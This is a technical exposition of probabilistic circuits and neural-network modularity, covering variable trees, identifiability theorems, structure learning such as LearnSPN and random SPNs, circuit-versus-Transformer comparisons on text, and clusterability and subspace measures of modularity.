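A parity circuit of any length can follow any variable tree, just as the four-bit circuit could pair its bits differently. Ignoring the order of left and right, there are 15 binary trees over four bits and about 8 × 10²¹ over 20 bits. For a given number of bits, every tree gives an equally small circuit.

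Parity is unusually symmetric, but the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues can restructure any smooth circuit with structured decomposability to follow any other tree over the same variables without changing the distribution. In the worst case, the circuit's size can grow exponentially.

Circuit size can therefore favour one tree over another. Suppose A always equals B, C always equals D, and each pair is an independent fair coin toss. A tree that first separates {A, B} from {C, D} needs only one product at the top, while a tree that first separates {A, C} from {B, D} needs at least four. This is because the 16 probabilities form a matrix, with one row for each setting of A and C and one column for each setting of B and D, that has ¼ along its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The matrix has rank 4, and each product contributes only a matrix of rank 1. For parity, the corresponding rank is 2 for every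 split. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes a measure that combines such ranks across a whole tree. A small circuit is thus some evidence that its grouping suits the distribution, although several groupings may suit it equally well.

### When the parts are unique

Statisticians call a structure identifiable if no other structure in the same class of models could have produced the observed distribution. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) points out that such definitions assume the data come from a model in that class.

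The best-understood class for this purpose is circuits with a single sum node over products of all the variables. Such a circuit's probability table is a tensor, an array with one dimension per variable, and the circuit expresses it as a sum of simple products. *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits* (2021) describes this correspondence, which makes theorems about tensors applicable to shallow circuits.

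In the Rain and Umbrella example, splitting on Rain no longer works once a third variable is added. If Puddles has probability 0.9 in the high branch and 0.1 in the low branch, the probability of all three is ½ × 0.729 + ½ × 0.001 = 0.365, so the probability of an umbrella and puddles given rain is 0.365 / 0.5 = 0.73. If the circuit simply split on Rain, Umbrella and Puddles would be independent given rain, and this probability would be 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67.

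A theorem by Joseph Kruskal from 1977, which *Masked prediction tasks* (2022) restates, rules out every other alternative with two branches too. It covers three-way tensors that are sums of R products. The products are unique, apart from their order and scaling, if

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2R + 2.

For each variable, k is the largest number such that any k of its R distributions are linearly independent. Here R is 2 and every variable has the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are linearly independent. Each k is therefore 2, and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 just meets the condition. Because probabilities add up to 1, the scaling is fixed and only the order of the branches is undetermined. Researchers can only estimate the table from data, but *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) proves a version of the theorem that tolerates small errors.

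*On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali, 2018) proves that a mixture of K products is identifiable, up to the order of its branches, if at least 2K − 1 variables are "strongly separable", meaning that every value of the variable has a different probability in each branch. This threshold cannot be lowered in general, because the paper also constructs mixtures with 2K − 2 such variables that are not identifiable. The threshold for two branches is three variables, and Rain and Umbrella are only two.

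Tahmasebi and colleagues cite an earlier result that requires far fewer variables but allows exceptions. With eight branches and yes-or-no variables, seven variables are enough for almost all parameter settings, while the guarantee without exceptions needs 15. The exceptions can matter in practice, and they give the example of population genetics, where many variables have exactly the same distribution in several subpopulations.

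The theorems for shallow mixtures also give no assurance that a deep circuit's parts are unique. A 20-variable circuit with two branches at each sum node becomes a mixture of 524,288 products when written out in full. For that many branches, the result that allows exceptions would need 39 variables, and the guarantee would need more than a million. If the circuit has only two input nodes per variable, each variable has at most two distributions across all those branches, so no variable is strongly separable. The circuit's parts may still be unique, since a deep circuit is much more constrained than an arbitrary mixture of the same size.

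A distribution that has only one shallow circuit can have others once a second layer of sum nodes is allowed. The distribution over Rain, Umbrella and Puddles has only one circuit with two full products, but a deeper circuit gives exactly the same probabilities. It splits on Rain first and then mixes high and low versions of the other two variables, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 if it rains and 0.1 and 0.9 if it doesn't. A reader of this circuit would take rain to be the main division, while a reader of the shallow circuit would see a hidden condition that affects all three variables equally.

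Logical circuits can have a stronger form of uniqueness. *On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation* (2014) discusses sentential decision diagrams, which represent true-or-false functions and follow a variable tree. For a given tree, each function has exactly one diagram once redundant parts are removed in a standard way. This is useful for comparing functions, but a different tree generally gives a different diagram, and the function doesn't determine which tree to use.

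Researchers have also proved identifiability for related models with many hidden variables. *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the links between hidden and observed variables in these models, and an algorithm for checking it. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) proves identifiability, under its own assumptions, for models with several layers of discrete hidden variables. Neither result applies to deep probabilistic circuits in general.

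One response is to keep the uncertainty about structure instead of settling on a single circuit. In *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks*, Trapp, Peharz and colleagues (2019) fix the graph of sums and products, treat the scope of each node as unknown, and use the data to estimate how probable different assignments of scopes are. They criticise most learning programs, which return just one structure, for building it from a series of local decisions without defining what would make the whole structure a good one.

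## Where the partitions come from and whether they match the data

Decomposability requires every product node to divide its variables into disjoint groups, but it doesn't specify which groups. A designer can choose them by hand, a program can search for them in data, or they can be picked at random. The resulting circuits are all decomposable and give exact marginals of the distribution they represent. But the splits differ in how much they reveal about the data, and a bad split can prevent a circuit from fitting the data.

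### Splits from independence tests

The best-known program for learning a circuit's structure is LearnSPN, which Robert Gens and Pedro Domingos introduced in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (2013). It starts from a table with one row per example and one column per variable, and first tries to divide the columns into approximately independent groups. If this succeeds, it creates a product node with one child for each group. Otherwise it sorts the rows into clusters of similar examples and creates a sum node with one child for each cluster. It then repeats this on each smaller table. A table with a single column becomes an input node.

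Krakovna and Looks (2016), in *A Minimalistic Approach to Sum-Product Network Learning for Real Applications*, describe how the program divides the columns. It tests every pair of variables for independence and links each pair that fails. Variables joined by any chain of links form one group. Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2018), in *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks*, specify the test as a G-test, which compares the observed count O of each combination of values with the count E expected under independence:

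G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E).

If G exceeds a threshold, the program treats the two variables as dependent. Users usually choose the threshold by trying several values.

G grows with the number of rows, so the test may detect a dependence in a large dataset but miss the same dependence in a small one. For 100 days in the proportions of the traffic table, G for the bridge and the tunnel is about 10.1, above 3.84, the standard threshold for a 5% rate of false alarms. For 20 days in the same proportions, G is 2.0, so LearnSPN would put the two roads in separate groups.

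This problem gets worse further down the circuit because each round of clustering leaves fewer rows. When a table has too few rows for the test, LearnSPN treats all its remaining variables as independent. A product node near the inputs may therefore result only from a lack of data. Krakovna and Looks's faster variant, MiniSPN, can handle missing values, but it also assumes two variables are independent if too few rows contain values for both. They applied it to dates of life events from Google's Knowledge Graph, with about 95% of the values missing. If the gaps were random, any two dates would appear together in only about 25 of 10,000 rows.

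LearnSPN assigns each row entirely to one cluster, and Vergari and colleagues note that the share of rows in each cluster becomes the weight of that branch. Assigning whole rows limits which contexts the program can find. If the data record only the two roads, all days with the same pattern of jams go into the same cluster. Two clusters can fit the table exactly by splitting the days according to whether the bridge is jammed, or whether the tunnel is. But they can't recover the rain and dry regimes, because each regime contains all four patterns.

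A LearnSPN split is still more informative than most other kinds. It means that, within a particular set of examples, the program found no chain of pairwise dependences between the groups. The program repeats the tests in every cluster of examples, so the split can differ between clusters.

It is less clear that the whole hierarchy describes the data. MiniSPN tries only two clusters at a time and doesn't divide the columns until further clustering stops helping. Krakovna and Looks compared it with LearnSPN on 20 standard data sets. On the slowest, MiniSPN took two minutes instead of eight hours. They measured fit by average log-likelihood, the mean logarithm of the probability that a model gives to new examples, where higher values (here, closer to zero) are better. MiniSPN scored higher on 12 data sets and lower on eight, mostly by small margins, so differently organised circuits often fit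 about equally well. A clear exception was a data set of internet advertisements, on which MiniSPN scored −49.2 and LearnSPN scored −22.

### Trees built from mutual information

Mutual information measures how strong a dependence is, instead of only whether a test detects it. For two variables, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

which is zero exactly when they are independent. The G-test uses the same quantity, since G equals twice the number of rows times the mutual information in the sample, with natural logarithms in place of base 2.

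In the traffic table, the mutual information is 0.278 bits between the weather and the bridge, 0.214 bits between the weather and the tunnel, and 0.073 bits between the two roads. The Chow–Liu method (1968) connects all the variables in a tree, which has no loops, so that the total mutual information of the links is as large as possible. Here it links the weather to each road and leaves out the link between the roads, which is correct because the roads are independent once the weather is known. A program can convert such a tree into a variable tree and build a structured circuit on it.

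Variables that are close together in the resulting circuit tend to depend strongly on each other on average over the whole data set. The tree gives no information about dependences that hold only in some contexts, because the dependences are averaged over all contexts.

Methods that examine variables in pairs can also miss dependences among larger groups. In the uniform distribution over four-bit strings with an even number of ones, every pair of bits is independent. Given enough data and no falsely detected dependences, LearnSPN would separate all four bits at its first step and return a product of four fair coin distributions. This circuit is decomposable and easy to read, but it gives every string probability 1/16, when the even strings should have 1/8 and the odd ones 0. Every pair has zero mutual information, so the choice of Chow–Liu tree would also be arbitrary. An arbitrary tree does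 no harm here if training finds the right weights, because a parity circuit is equally small on every variable tree.

### Rectangles drawn by hand

Poon and Domingos fixed the splits in advance for their image-completion circuits. Each region is a rectangle of pixels, and each product node cuts a rectangle in two with a horizontal or vertical line. A sum node mixes the different cuts of a rectangle. A four-by-four image has six possible first cuts, three horizontal and three vertical.

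These rectangles reflect the designer's assumption that nearby pixels belong together. They would be the same if the training images were pure noise. Only the weights on the cuts come from the data, so only the weights show where the images tend to divide. Designers sometimes have better knowledge to build in, such as the hierarchies of parts and subparts that París and colleagues mention.

In 2012, Dennis and Ventura replaced the rectangles with clusters of pixels found in the data and reported better results. Their method represents each pixel as a list of its values across the training images and groups pixels whose lists are similar. Peharz, Geiger and Pernkopf pointed out that this assumes dependent variables have similar values. If one pixel is black whenever another is white, and white whenever the other is black, each determines the other completely, but their lists are as different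 as possible. Peharz and his colleagues instead started with models of a few variables and merged them step by step into larger ones, guided by tests of dependence.

### Random splits

In *Random Sum-Product Networks* (2019), Peharz, Vergari and colleagues asked how much the choice of splits matters. Their program randomly divides the variables into two halves, divides each half again, and continues to a chosen depth. It repeats this several times, starting from the full set of variables each time, so the circuit contains several random hierarchies under one root. Each group of variables gets a fixed number of nodes, and every pairing of nodes from two sibling groups becomes a product. Training adjusts only the weights and the input distributions.

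Two rounds of random halving divide the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit into four groups of 196. Any two pixels share a group about a quarter of the time, whether they are neighbours or at opposite corners, so the splits contain no information about digits. Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) noted in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, an earlier version of the work, that the model would do equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. In the 2019 experiments, a random circuit still classified 98.29% of test digits correctly. A standard neural network scored 98.05%, or 98.52% with extra training techniques.

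Random circuits are also easy to enlarge. *HyperSPNs* (2021) gives the example of a circuit for 1,000 variables with ten nodes per layer and ten copies of a binary tree, each with the variables in a different order. This circuit has about a million parameters.

In 2019, random splits seemed to do surprisingly well against learned ones. Peharz and colleagues compared random circuits with ID-SPN on the 20 standard data sets. ID-SPN was then the strongest single-model learner, and its input nodes can also model direct dependences between variables, but it was significantly better on only seven data sets. The random circuits also had a higher average log-likelihood than LearnSPN on 12 of the 20. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024), a review, summarises the finding by saying that a sufficiently large ensemble of random structures performs comparably to learned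 ones.

The comparison with LearnSPN doesn't isolate the effect of the splits, though, because LearnSPN takes its weights directly from the cluster sizes, while all the random circuits' parameters were trained for up to 100 rounds. Trapp and colleagues also list results for LearnSPN circuits with trained weights. These beat random circuits on 13 data sets, lost on six and tied on one. They lost by at most about 1.2, but several of their wins were large. The table gives average log-likelihoods for five of the data sets. Its last column shows Trapp and colleagues' own method, which infers the scopes from data.

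| Data set | LearnSPN | LearnSPN, trained weights | Random splits | Inferred scopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netflix | −57.33 | −56.78 | −56.85 | −56.31 |
| Book | −35.89 | −35.01 | −34.68 | −34.13 |
| Accidents | −30.04 | −27.70 | −35.49 | −34.10 |
| DNA | −82.52 | −84.92 | −97.23 | −92.95 |
| Ad | −19.73 | −27.20 | −48.47 | −63.80 |

On datasets like Netflix and Book, the weights can apparently compensate for arbitrary splits, so a good score there is not evidence that the groups reflect structure in the data. The random circuits did much worse on Accidents, DNA and Ad, so the splits probably matter more for those datasets.

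Inferring the scopes beat random splits on 18 of the 20 data sets. The method also averages over many sampled circuits, which may explain some of the gain. It closed only a small part of the gap between random splits and LearnSPN on Accidents and DNA, and it did worse than random splits on Ad. One possible reason is that LearnSPN tailors each split to a particular cluster of examples.

### What large circuits use now

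Recent work on large circuits has largely moved away from learning a separate split for each context. In their 2026 comparison of circuits with language models, Zhao and colleagues report that architectures for scaling circuits mostly rely on structured decomposability, where all the products in a circuit follow one variable tree. This makes the circuits efficient, but the same tree has to suit every example.

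For text, the tree can follow the order of the words. Zhao and colleagues use hidden Markov models, which process a sequence one step at a time, and circuits that repeatedly halve the sequence. The variables in these circuits are positions, such as "the fifth token" (a token is a word or piece of a word). A group of positions could therefore hold a complete phrase in one sentence and parts of two phrases in the next.

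### Why circuits trail Transformers on text

Zhao and colleagues treat both circuits and Transformers as predictors of the next token. A circuit can make these predictions because it can compute the exact probability of each possible next token given the earlier ones. They identify two reasons why circuits predict text less well than Transformers.

One is that a circuit's prediction is a weighted average of a limited set of distributions over the vocabulary, one for each hidden state. This is unrelated to how the circuit divides its variables. With two hidden states, at most two different words can ever get a probability near 1. A Transformer instead gives every word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. With two internal numbers, it can give any of three words a probability near 1 if the words' directions are 120 degrees apart,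 as in the earlier example of superposition.

To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model a logit output. On the Penn Treebank, its loss became comparable to that of a two-layer Transformer. The loss is the average negative log probability given to the correct token, so lower is better. The logit output also helped on a larger sample of Wikipedia text, but a gap remained. At least part of the circuits' disadvantage on text therefore comes from the output.

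The other reason is the fixed variable tree. Attention heads in a Transformer can combine different positions for different inputs, whereas a structured circuit always combines the same groups in the same order. To compare the two, Zhao and colleagues use separation rank. For a function f and a division of its variables into A and B, this is the smallest R for which

f(x_A, x_B) = g₁(x_A) h₁(x_B) + … + g_R(x_A) h_R(x_B).

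In the coin-toss example, the matrix rank of the probability table determined the number of products. The rank is 1 when groups A and B are independent, and a higher rank means a more complex dependence between them.

The required rank depends on how the positions are divided, as an example with copied tokens shows. Suppose a and b are random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and a sequence is either a, a, b, b or a, b, a, b. The circuit's tree pairs position 1 with 2 and position 3 with 4. Let d be the largest number of linearly independent functions that any group in the tree can pass to the rest of the circuit.

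| Division of the positions | Rank of a, a, b, b | Rank of a, b, a, b | Upper limit for the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} from {3, 4} | 1 | V² | d |
| {1, 3} from {2, 4} | V² | 1 | d² |

The circuit can represent the first pattern exactly with d = V, but the second requires d = V² because all the information about both tokens has to pass through the group {1, 2}. The difference grows with sequence length. If the second half of a 32-token sequence copies the first, a tree that starts by separating the halves needs V¹⁶ functions, while a tree that pairs each token with its copy needs V.

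By the main theorem, every structured circuit has some division, aligned with its variable tree, for which the logarithm of the separation rank is of order T log d, where T is the number of variables. An earlier result for Transformers gives order d log d, where d is the size of the internal vectors. Zhao and colleagues consider the two comparable because T and d are often of similar size in language models. A circuit can therefore match a Transformer's rank only on divisions aligned with the circuit's tree. The proof gives an upper limit for the circuit, so it doesn't show that a trained circuit reaches that rank.

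### Matched and mismatched trees

Zhao and colleagues used two artificial datasets, local and distant, to test the effect of alignment. In the local data, each random token appears twice in a row. In the distant data, the second half of the sequence repeats the first. They trained two circuits that differed only in the order of the variables at the leaves of the tree. One pairs neighbouring tokens and the other pairs tokens half a sequence apart. The table gives their losses and those of a Transformer with about four million parameters.

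| Model | Local data | Distant data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit that pairs neighbours | 3.158 | 6.297 |
| Circuit that pairs distant tokens | 6.283 | 3.144 |
| Transformer | 3.018 | 3.018 |

A matched tree brings the circuit's loss close to the Transformer's, while a mismatched tree doubles the loss. The reported losses are consistent with sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, with the loss averaged over the 31 tokens after the first. Fifteen of these are new random tokens that no model can predict, so the lowest possible loss is 15/31 × ln 512, or about 3.02. The Transformer reaches this on both data sets. Guessing every token at random would give a loss of ln 512, or about 6.24, so on this reading the mismatched circuits learned nothing about the copying. The paper's appendix describes scoring only the second half of the distant sequences, but a model that had learned to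 copy would then have a loss near zero, which doesn't match the table.

Both circuits are decomposable and give exact marginals of the distributions they have learned, so checking those properties would not show that one has captured the pattern in the data and the other has missed it completely.

### Transformers with fixed attention

To test whether this problem is specific to circuits or applies to fixed routing in general, Zhao and colleagues trained three Transformers on an equal mixture of local and distant sequences. One had ordinary attention. The other two restricted attention to a fixed tree, one suited to the local pattern and the other to the distant pattern. The ordinary Transformer had a loss of 3.077, compared with 3.312 for the local tree and 3.154 for the distant tree. On the Penn Treebank, the losses were 3.818, 3.827 and 3.871, in the same order.

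Zhao and colleagues conclude that fixed routing worsens performance in any family of models. The averages support this, but the evidence is weak. On artificial data, the local tree's loss varied by 0.461 between runs, about twice the gap between its loss and the ordinary Transformer's. On real text, the differences are small.

The penalty was also much smaller, at most about 0.24 on the artificial data, compared with more than 3 for circuits with a mismatched tree. Fixed routing alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the circuits' failure. Another likely cause is that a group of circuit nodes can pass on only a limited number of functions, whereas a Transformer can pack information about many tokens into one vector of unrestricted numbers, even if that vector has to follow an unsuitable route.

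### Mixing several trees

A circuit can avoid committing to one tree by placing circuits with different trees under a shared sum node, which keeps it decomposable but no longer structured. Zhao and colleagues prove that some functions have a small (polynomial-size) decomposable circuit but no small structured one. Their proof uses a switch variable s that selects function A when s is 1 and function B when s is 0, where no single tree gives small circuits for both. If the whole function had a small structured circuit, fixing s to 1 and then to 0 would give small circuits for A and B on the same tree, which is a contradiction.

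On the mixed artificial data, the best single tree had a loss of 6.219. Joining circuits that had first been trained separately, each with its own tree, lowered the loss to 5.431. Training the same mixture from scratch lowered it only to 6.117, so most of the gain came from training the circuits separately first.

Even a loss of 5.431 is much higher than it could be. An equal mixture gives each sequence at least half the probability given by whichever component models it better, so its loss exceeds that component's by at most ln 2 per sequence, or about 0.02 per token. If the components were as good as the matched circuits in the earlier test, the mixture's loss should be about 3.2. Either these components were worse or the training didn't combine them well.

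The benefit shrank on real text. On a small collection of airline-travel queries, the loss fell from 6.975 for the best single tree to 6.779 for the pretrained mixture and 6.755 for the one trained from scratch. On the Penn Treebank, neither the pretrained mixture of nine trees nor the one trained from scratch improved on the best single tree. These circuits were small, with eight nodes per group for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so each tree could only average eight distributions at any position. This limit may have hidden some of the benefit of better routing.

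Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results on separation rank describe worst cases and that their evidence about routing comes mainly from artificial data. How to train circuits well when they use several trees remains an open problem.

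## Modularity in neural networks and how it is measured

Ordinary neural networks have no equivalent of the scope check for decomposability, so researchers have to propose a division and then measure how separate the parts are. They use "modularity" for at least three properties: dense connections within groups of neurons, parts whose removal harms one ability but not another, and separate directions in activation space. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

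### Densely connected groups

Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are dense within groups of neurons and sparse between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured it in image classifiers by treating each network as a graph. The neurons are the points of the graph, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. For a division into groups X₁, …, Xₖ, the normalised cut is

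n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ),

where W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the link strengths of every neuron in the group. Suppose each of two groups has internal links with a total strength of 4, and the links between the groups have a total strength of 2. An internal link counts twice in the volume because both its ends are in the group. Each volume is therefore 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside it. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

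Finding the best division is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues used a standard approximate method called spectral clustering. Unequal weights can produce some clustering by chance, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. In one test they trained ten small networks to classify pictures of clothing, pruned 90% of the weights and divided each network into four groups. All ten were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled versions, but the difference was small. The average n-cut was 1.73, against 2.01 after shuffling, so about 43% of the link strength ran between groups, compared with 50%. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

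Another common score, Q, compares the links inside groups with what random wiring would produce. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, give it as

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m),

where the sum covers pairs of neurons in the same group. Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total link strength of neuron i, and m is the total for the network.

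Researchers can calculate the n-cut or Q without running the network. This is convenient, but it means that neither measure gives direct information about what any group does. Filan and colleagues found a hint that clusterability is connected to function when they trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. Networks trained to add the two digits (keeping only the last digit of the sum) could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on pairs in which both halves showed the same digit.

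### Abilities that fail separately

Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of a network support different abilities. The standard test is double dissociation, which comes from neuroscience. In a double dissociation, damage to part A harms ability 1 and spares ability 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. If we know only that damage to A harms arithmetic and spares grammar, arithmetic may be more fragile, so that damage anywhere would harm it first. Finding a part B where damage harms grammar and spares arithmetic rules out that explanation.

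Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional parts among individual weights. They argued that clustering neurons can mislead because two computations may pass through the same neurons while using different weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask to perform well on one chosen task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The mask can't rescale a weight, which limits how much it can build a new function out of the old network. Inverting the mask removes the selected weights and keeps the others.

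In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. With the mask trained on the first sum, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) had 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the second. With the mask inverted, it had 2% on the first and 100% on the second. This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but the network had learned addition twice, in separate weights, so someone who worked out how one part adds would still have to study the other.

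When Csordás and colleagues trained a network to do addition and multiplication with shared inputs and outputs, the weights used for the two operations overlapped less in the middle layers than at the input and output. They concluded that ordinary networks tend to develop specialised parts but rarely reuse them when the same function is needed elsewhere. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered almost exclusively for one class. Without the weights for "airplane", a network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

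### Why dense groups need not specialise

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters found from a network's weights were functionally important. They removed each cluster within a layer and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clusters were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but they weren't always more important than the random groups on average. Even a large loss of overall accuracy doesn't show which ability a cluster supports.

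In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) ran a more controlled experiment, imposing the structure in advance. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons, with every possible connection inside each module and only a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each module saw one handwritten digit, and the correct output was one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity. This setting seems ideal for specialisation, because each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, "odd" or "even".

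For these networks Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), with a maximum of 0.5. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and a sharp rise only as Q approached the maximum. This may be because a high Q still leaves many connections between the modules. At Q = 0.4, p is 1/9, which leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, far more than a module needs to send one bit. Each module can learn a lot about the other's digit, and little in the training discourages it from doing so.

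Specialisation also changed over time. In networks with many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a module could look specialised at one step and not at the next. Specialisation was stronger when neurons and connections were scarce, and weaker when the two digits were correlated or both modules saw both digits.

Béna and Goodman also cite evidence that double dissociations can mislead if researchers damage only one part at a time. For example, if two parts can each perform a task, removing either one may have no effect even though the network normally uses both.

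### Specialised neurons in large language models

Recent evidence suggests that large language models have some functional modularity at the level of neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning, a division based on networks in the human brain.

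Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes, the researchers multiplied the change in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, by replacing their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on the other tasks.

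| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Replacing the activations with averages or zeros gave similar results. In the much smaller GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues found only the broad division between language and everything else.

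The result is strong evidence that some neurons in language models have specialised roles, but it doesn't show that they form four self-contained modules. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Some tasks in a domain are also close variants, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, which probably accounts for part of the overlap within domains.

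The number of modules may also depend on the method. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the neurons of a smaller model into as many modules as the researcher chooses. When that number is raised from 10 to 20, the module for algorithmic programming splits into several narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code.

### Separate directions in shared neurons

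Two functions can also be separate when every neuron takes part in both. Suppose a network needs two numbers, a for one task and b for another, and stores them in two neurons as

n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b.

Ablating either neuron damages both tasks, because neither a nor b can be recovered from the other neuron alone. But n₁ + n₂ = 2a and n₁ − n₂ = 2b, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one direction for each task. Removing the first direction erases a and leaves b intact. A network has subspace modularity when its separable parts are sets of directions in activation space instead of sets of neurons.

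A rotation isn't always enough. If n₁ = a + b and n₂ = b, the directions that carry a and b are 45 degrees apart, and no rotation can put them on perpendicular axes. A more general linear map can, since n₁ − n₂ = a and n₂ = b.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a graded test. They multiply a layer's activations h by a square matrix Q (unrelated to the score Q) and cut the result into three blocks:

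Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the residual block is for everything else. The matrix comes from one of three nested families. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if the functions already use different neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the axes. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew them, within a limit on its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. The most restrictive family that succeeds shows how the network arranges the two functions.

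### Dissociations in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. They focused on two tasks with no computation in common. The "Anti" task requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and "DM1" requires it to report the stronger of two stimuli.

To find the matrix, they trained it together with two simple linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

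loss(f_A(z_A), y_A) + loss(f_B(z_B), y_B) + a penalty,

where y_A and y_B are the correct outputs for the two tasks and the penalty keeps the matrix within its family. This rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task. It doesn't directly reward a block for excluding information about the other task.

The ablation test then runs the original network on new trials. At every time step it applies the matrix, sets one block to zero, maps the result back to ordinary activations and lets the network continue. The double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if this difference is negative.

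The following results, averaged over ten networks, come from a related experiment in which a network judges either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal.

| Ablated block | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops average 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones 0.036 and 0.026, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Because guessing is right half the time, even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37 here. Only the linear maps worked in this experiment, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

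For Anti and DM1, the result depended on the networks' activation function. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU, and tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1.

| Division | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

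In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied mainly in one of the two tasks, and removing sets of neurons was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, only 30% did, and removing neurons did not separate the tasks. Earlier researchers had concluded from such measurements that tanh networks lack modular structure. The rotation and the linear map show that the tasks are partly separable in the tanh networks, though less cleanly than in the softplus networks.

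The softplus column also shows that the search is imperfect. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as well as the best rotation, but the linear map that training found scored slightly lower. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the functions are inseparable.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained the matrices on comparisons between examples. They repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. In the content block, training pulled together pictures of the same scene in different styles. In the style block, it pulled together pictures of different scenes in the same style. For language, they used paraphrases as examples with the same meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words as examples with the same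 syntax.

They then looked up each example's nearest neighbours in each block. For images, the style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio is defined the same way, with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, a score of 0 means that the right match turns up equally often in both blocks, and 1 means that it turns up only in the intended block. The table shows the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and Pythia 410M, a language model. The Pythia scores use only the single nearest neighbour.

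| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Meaning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

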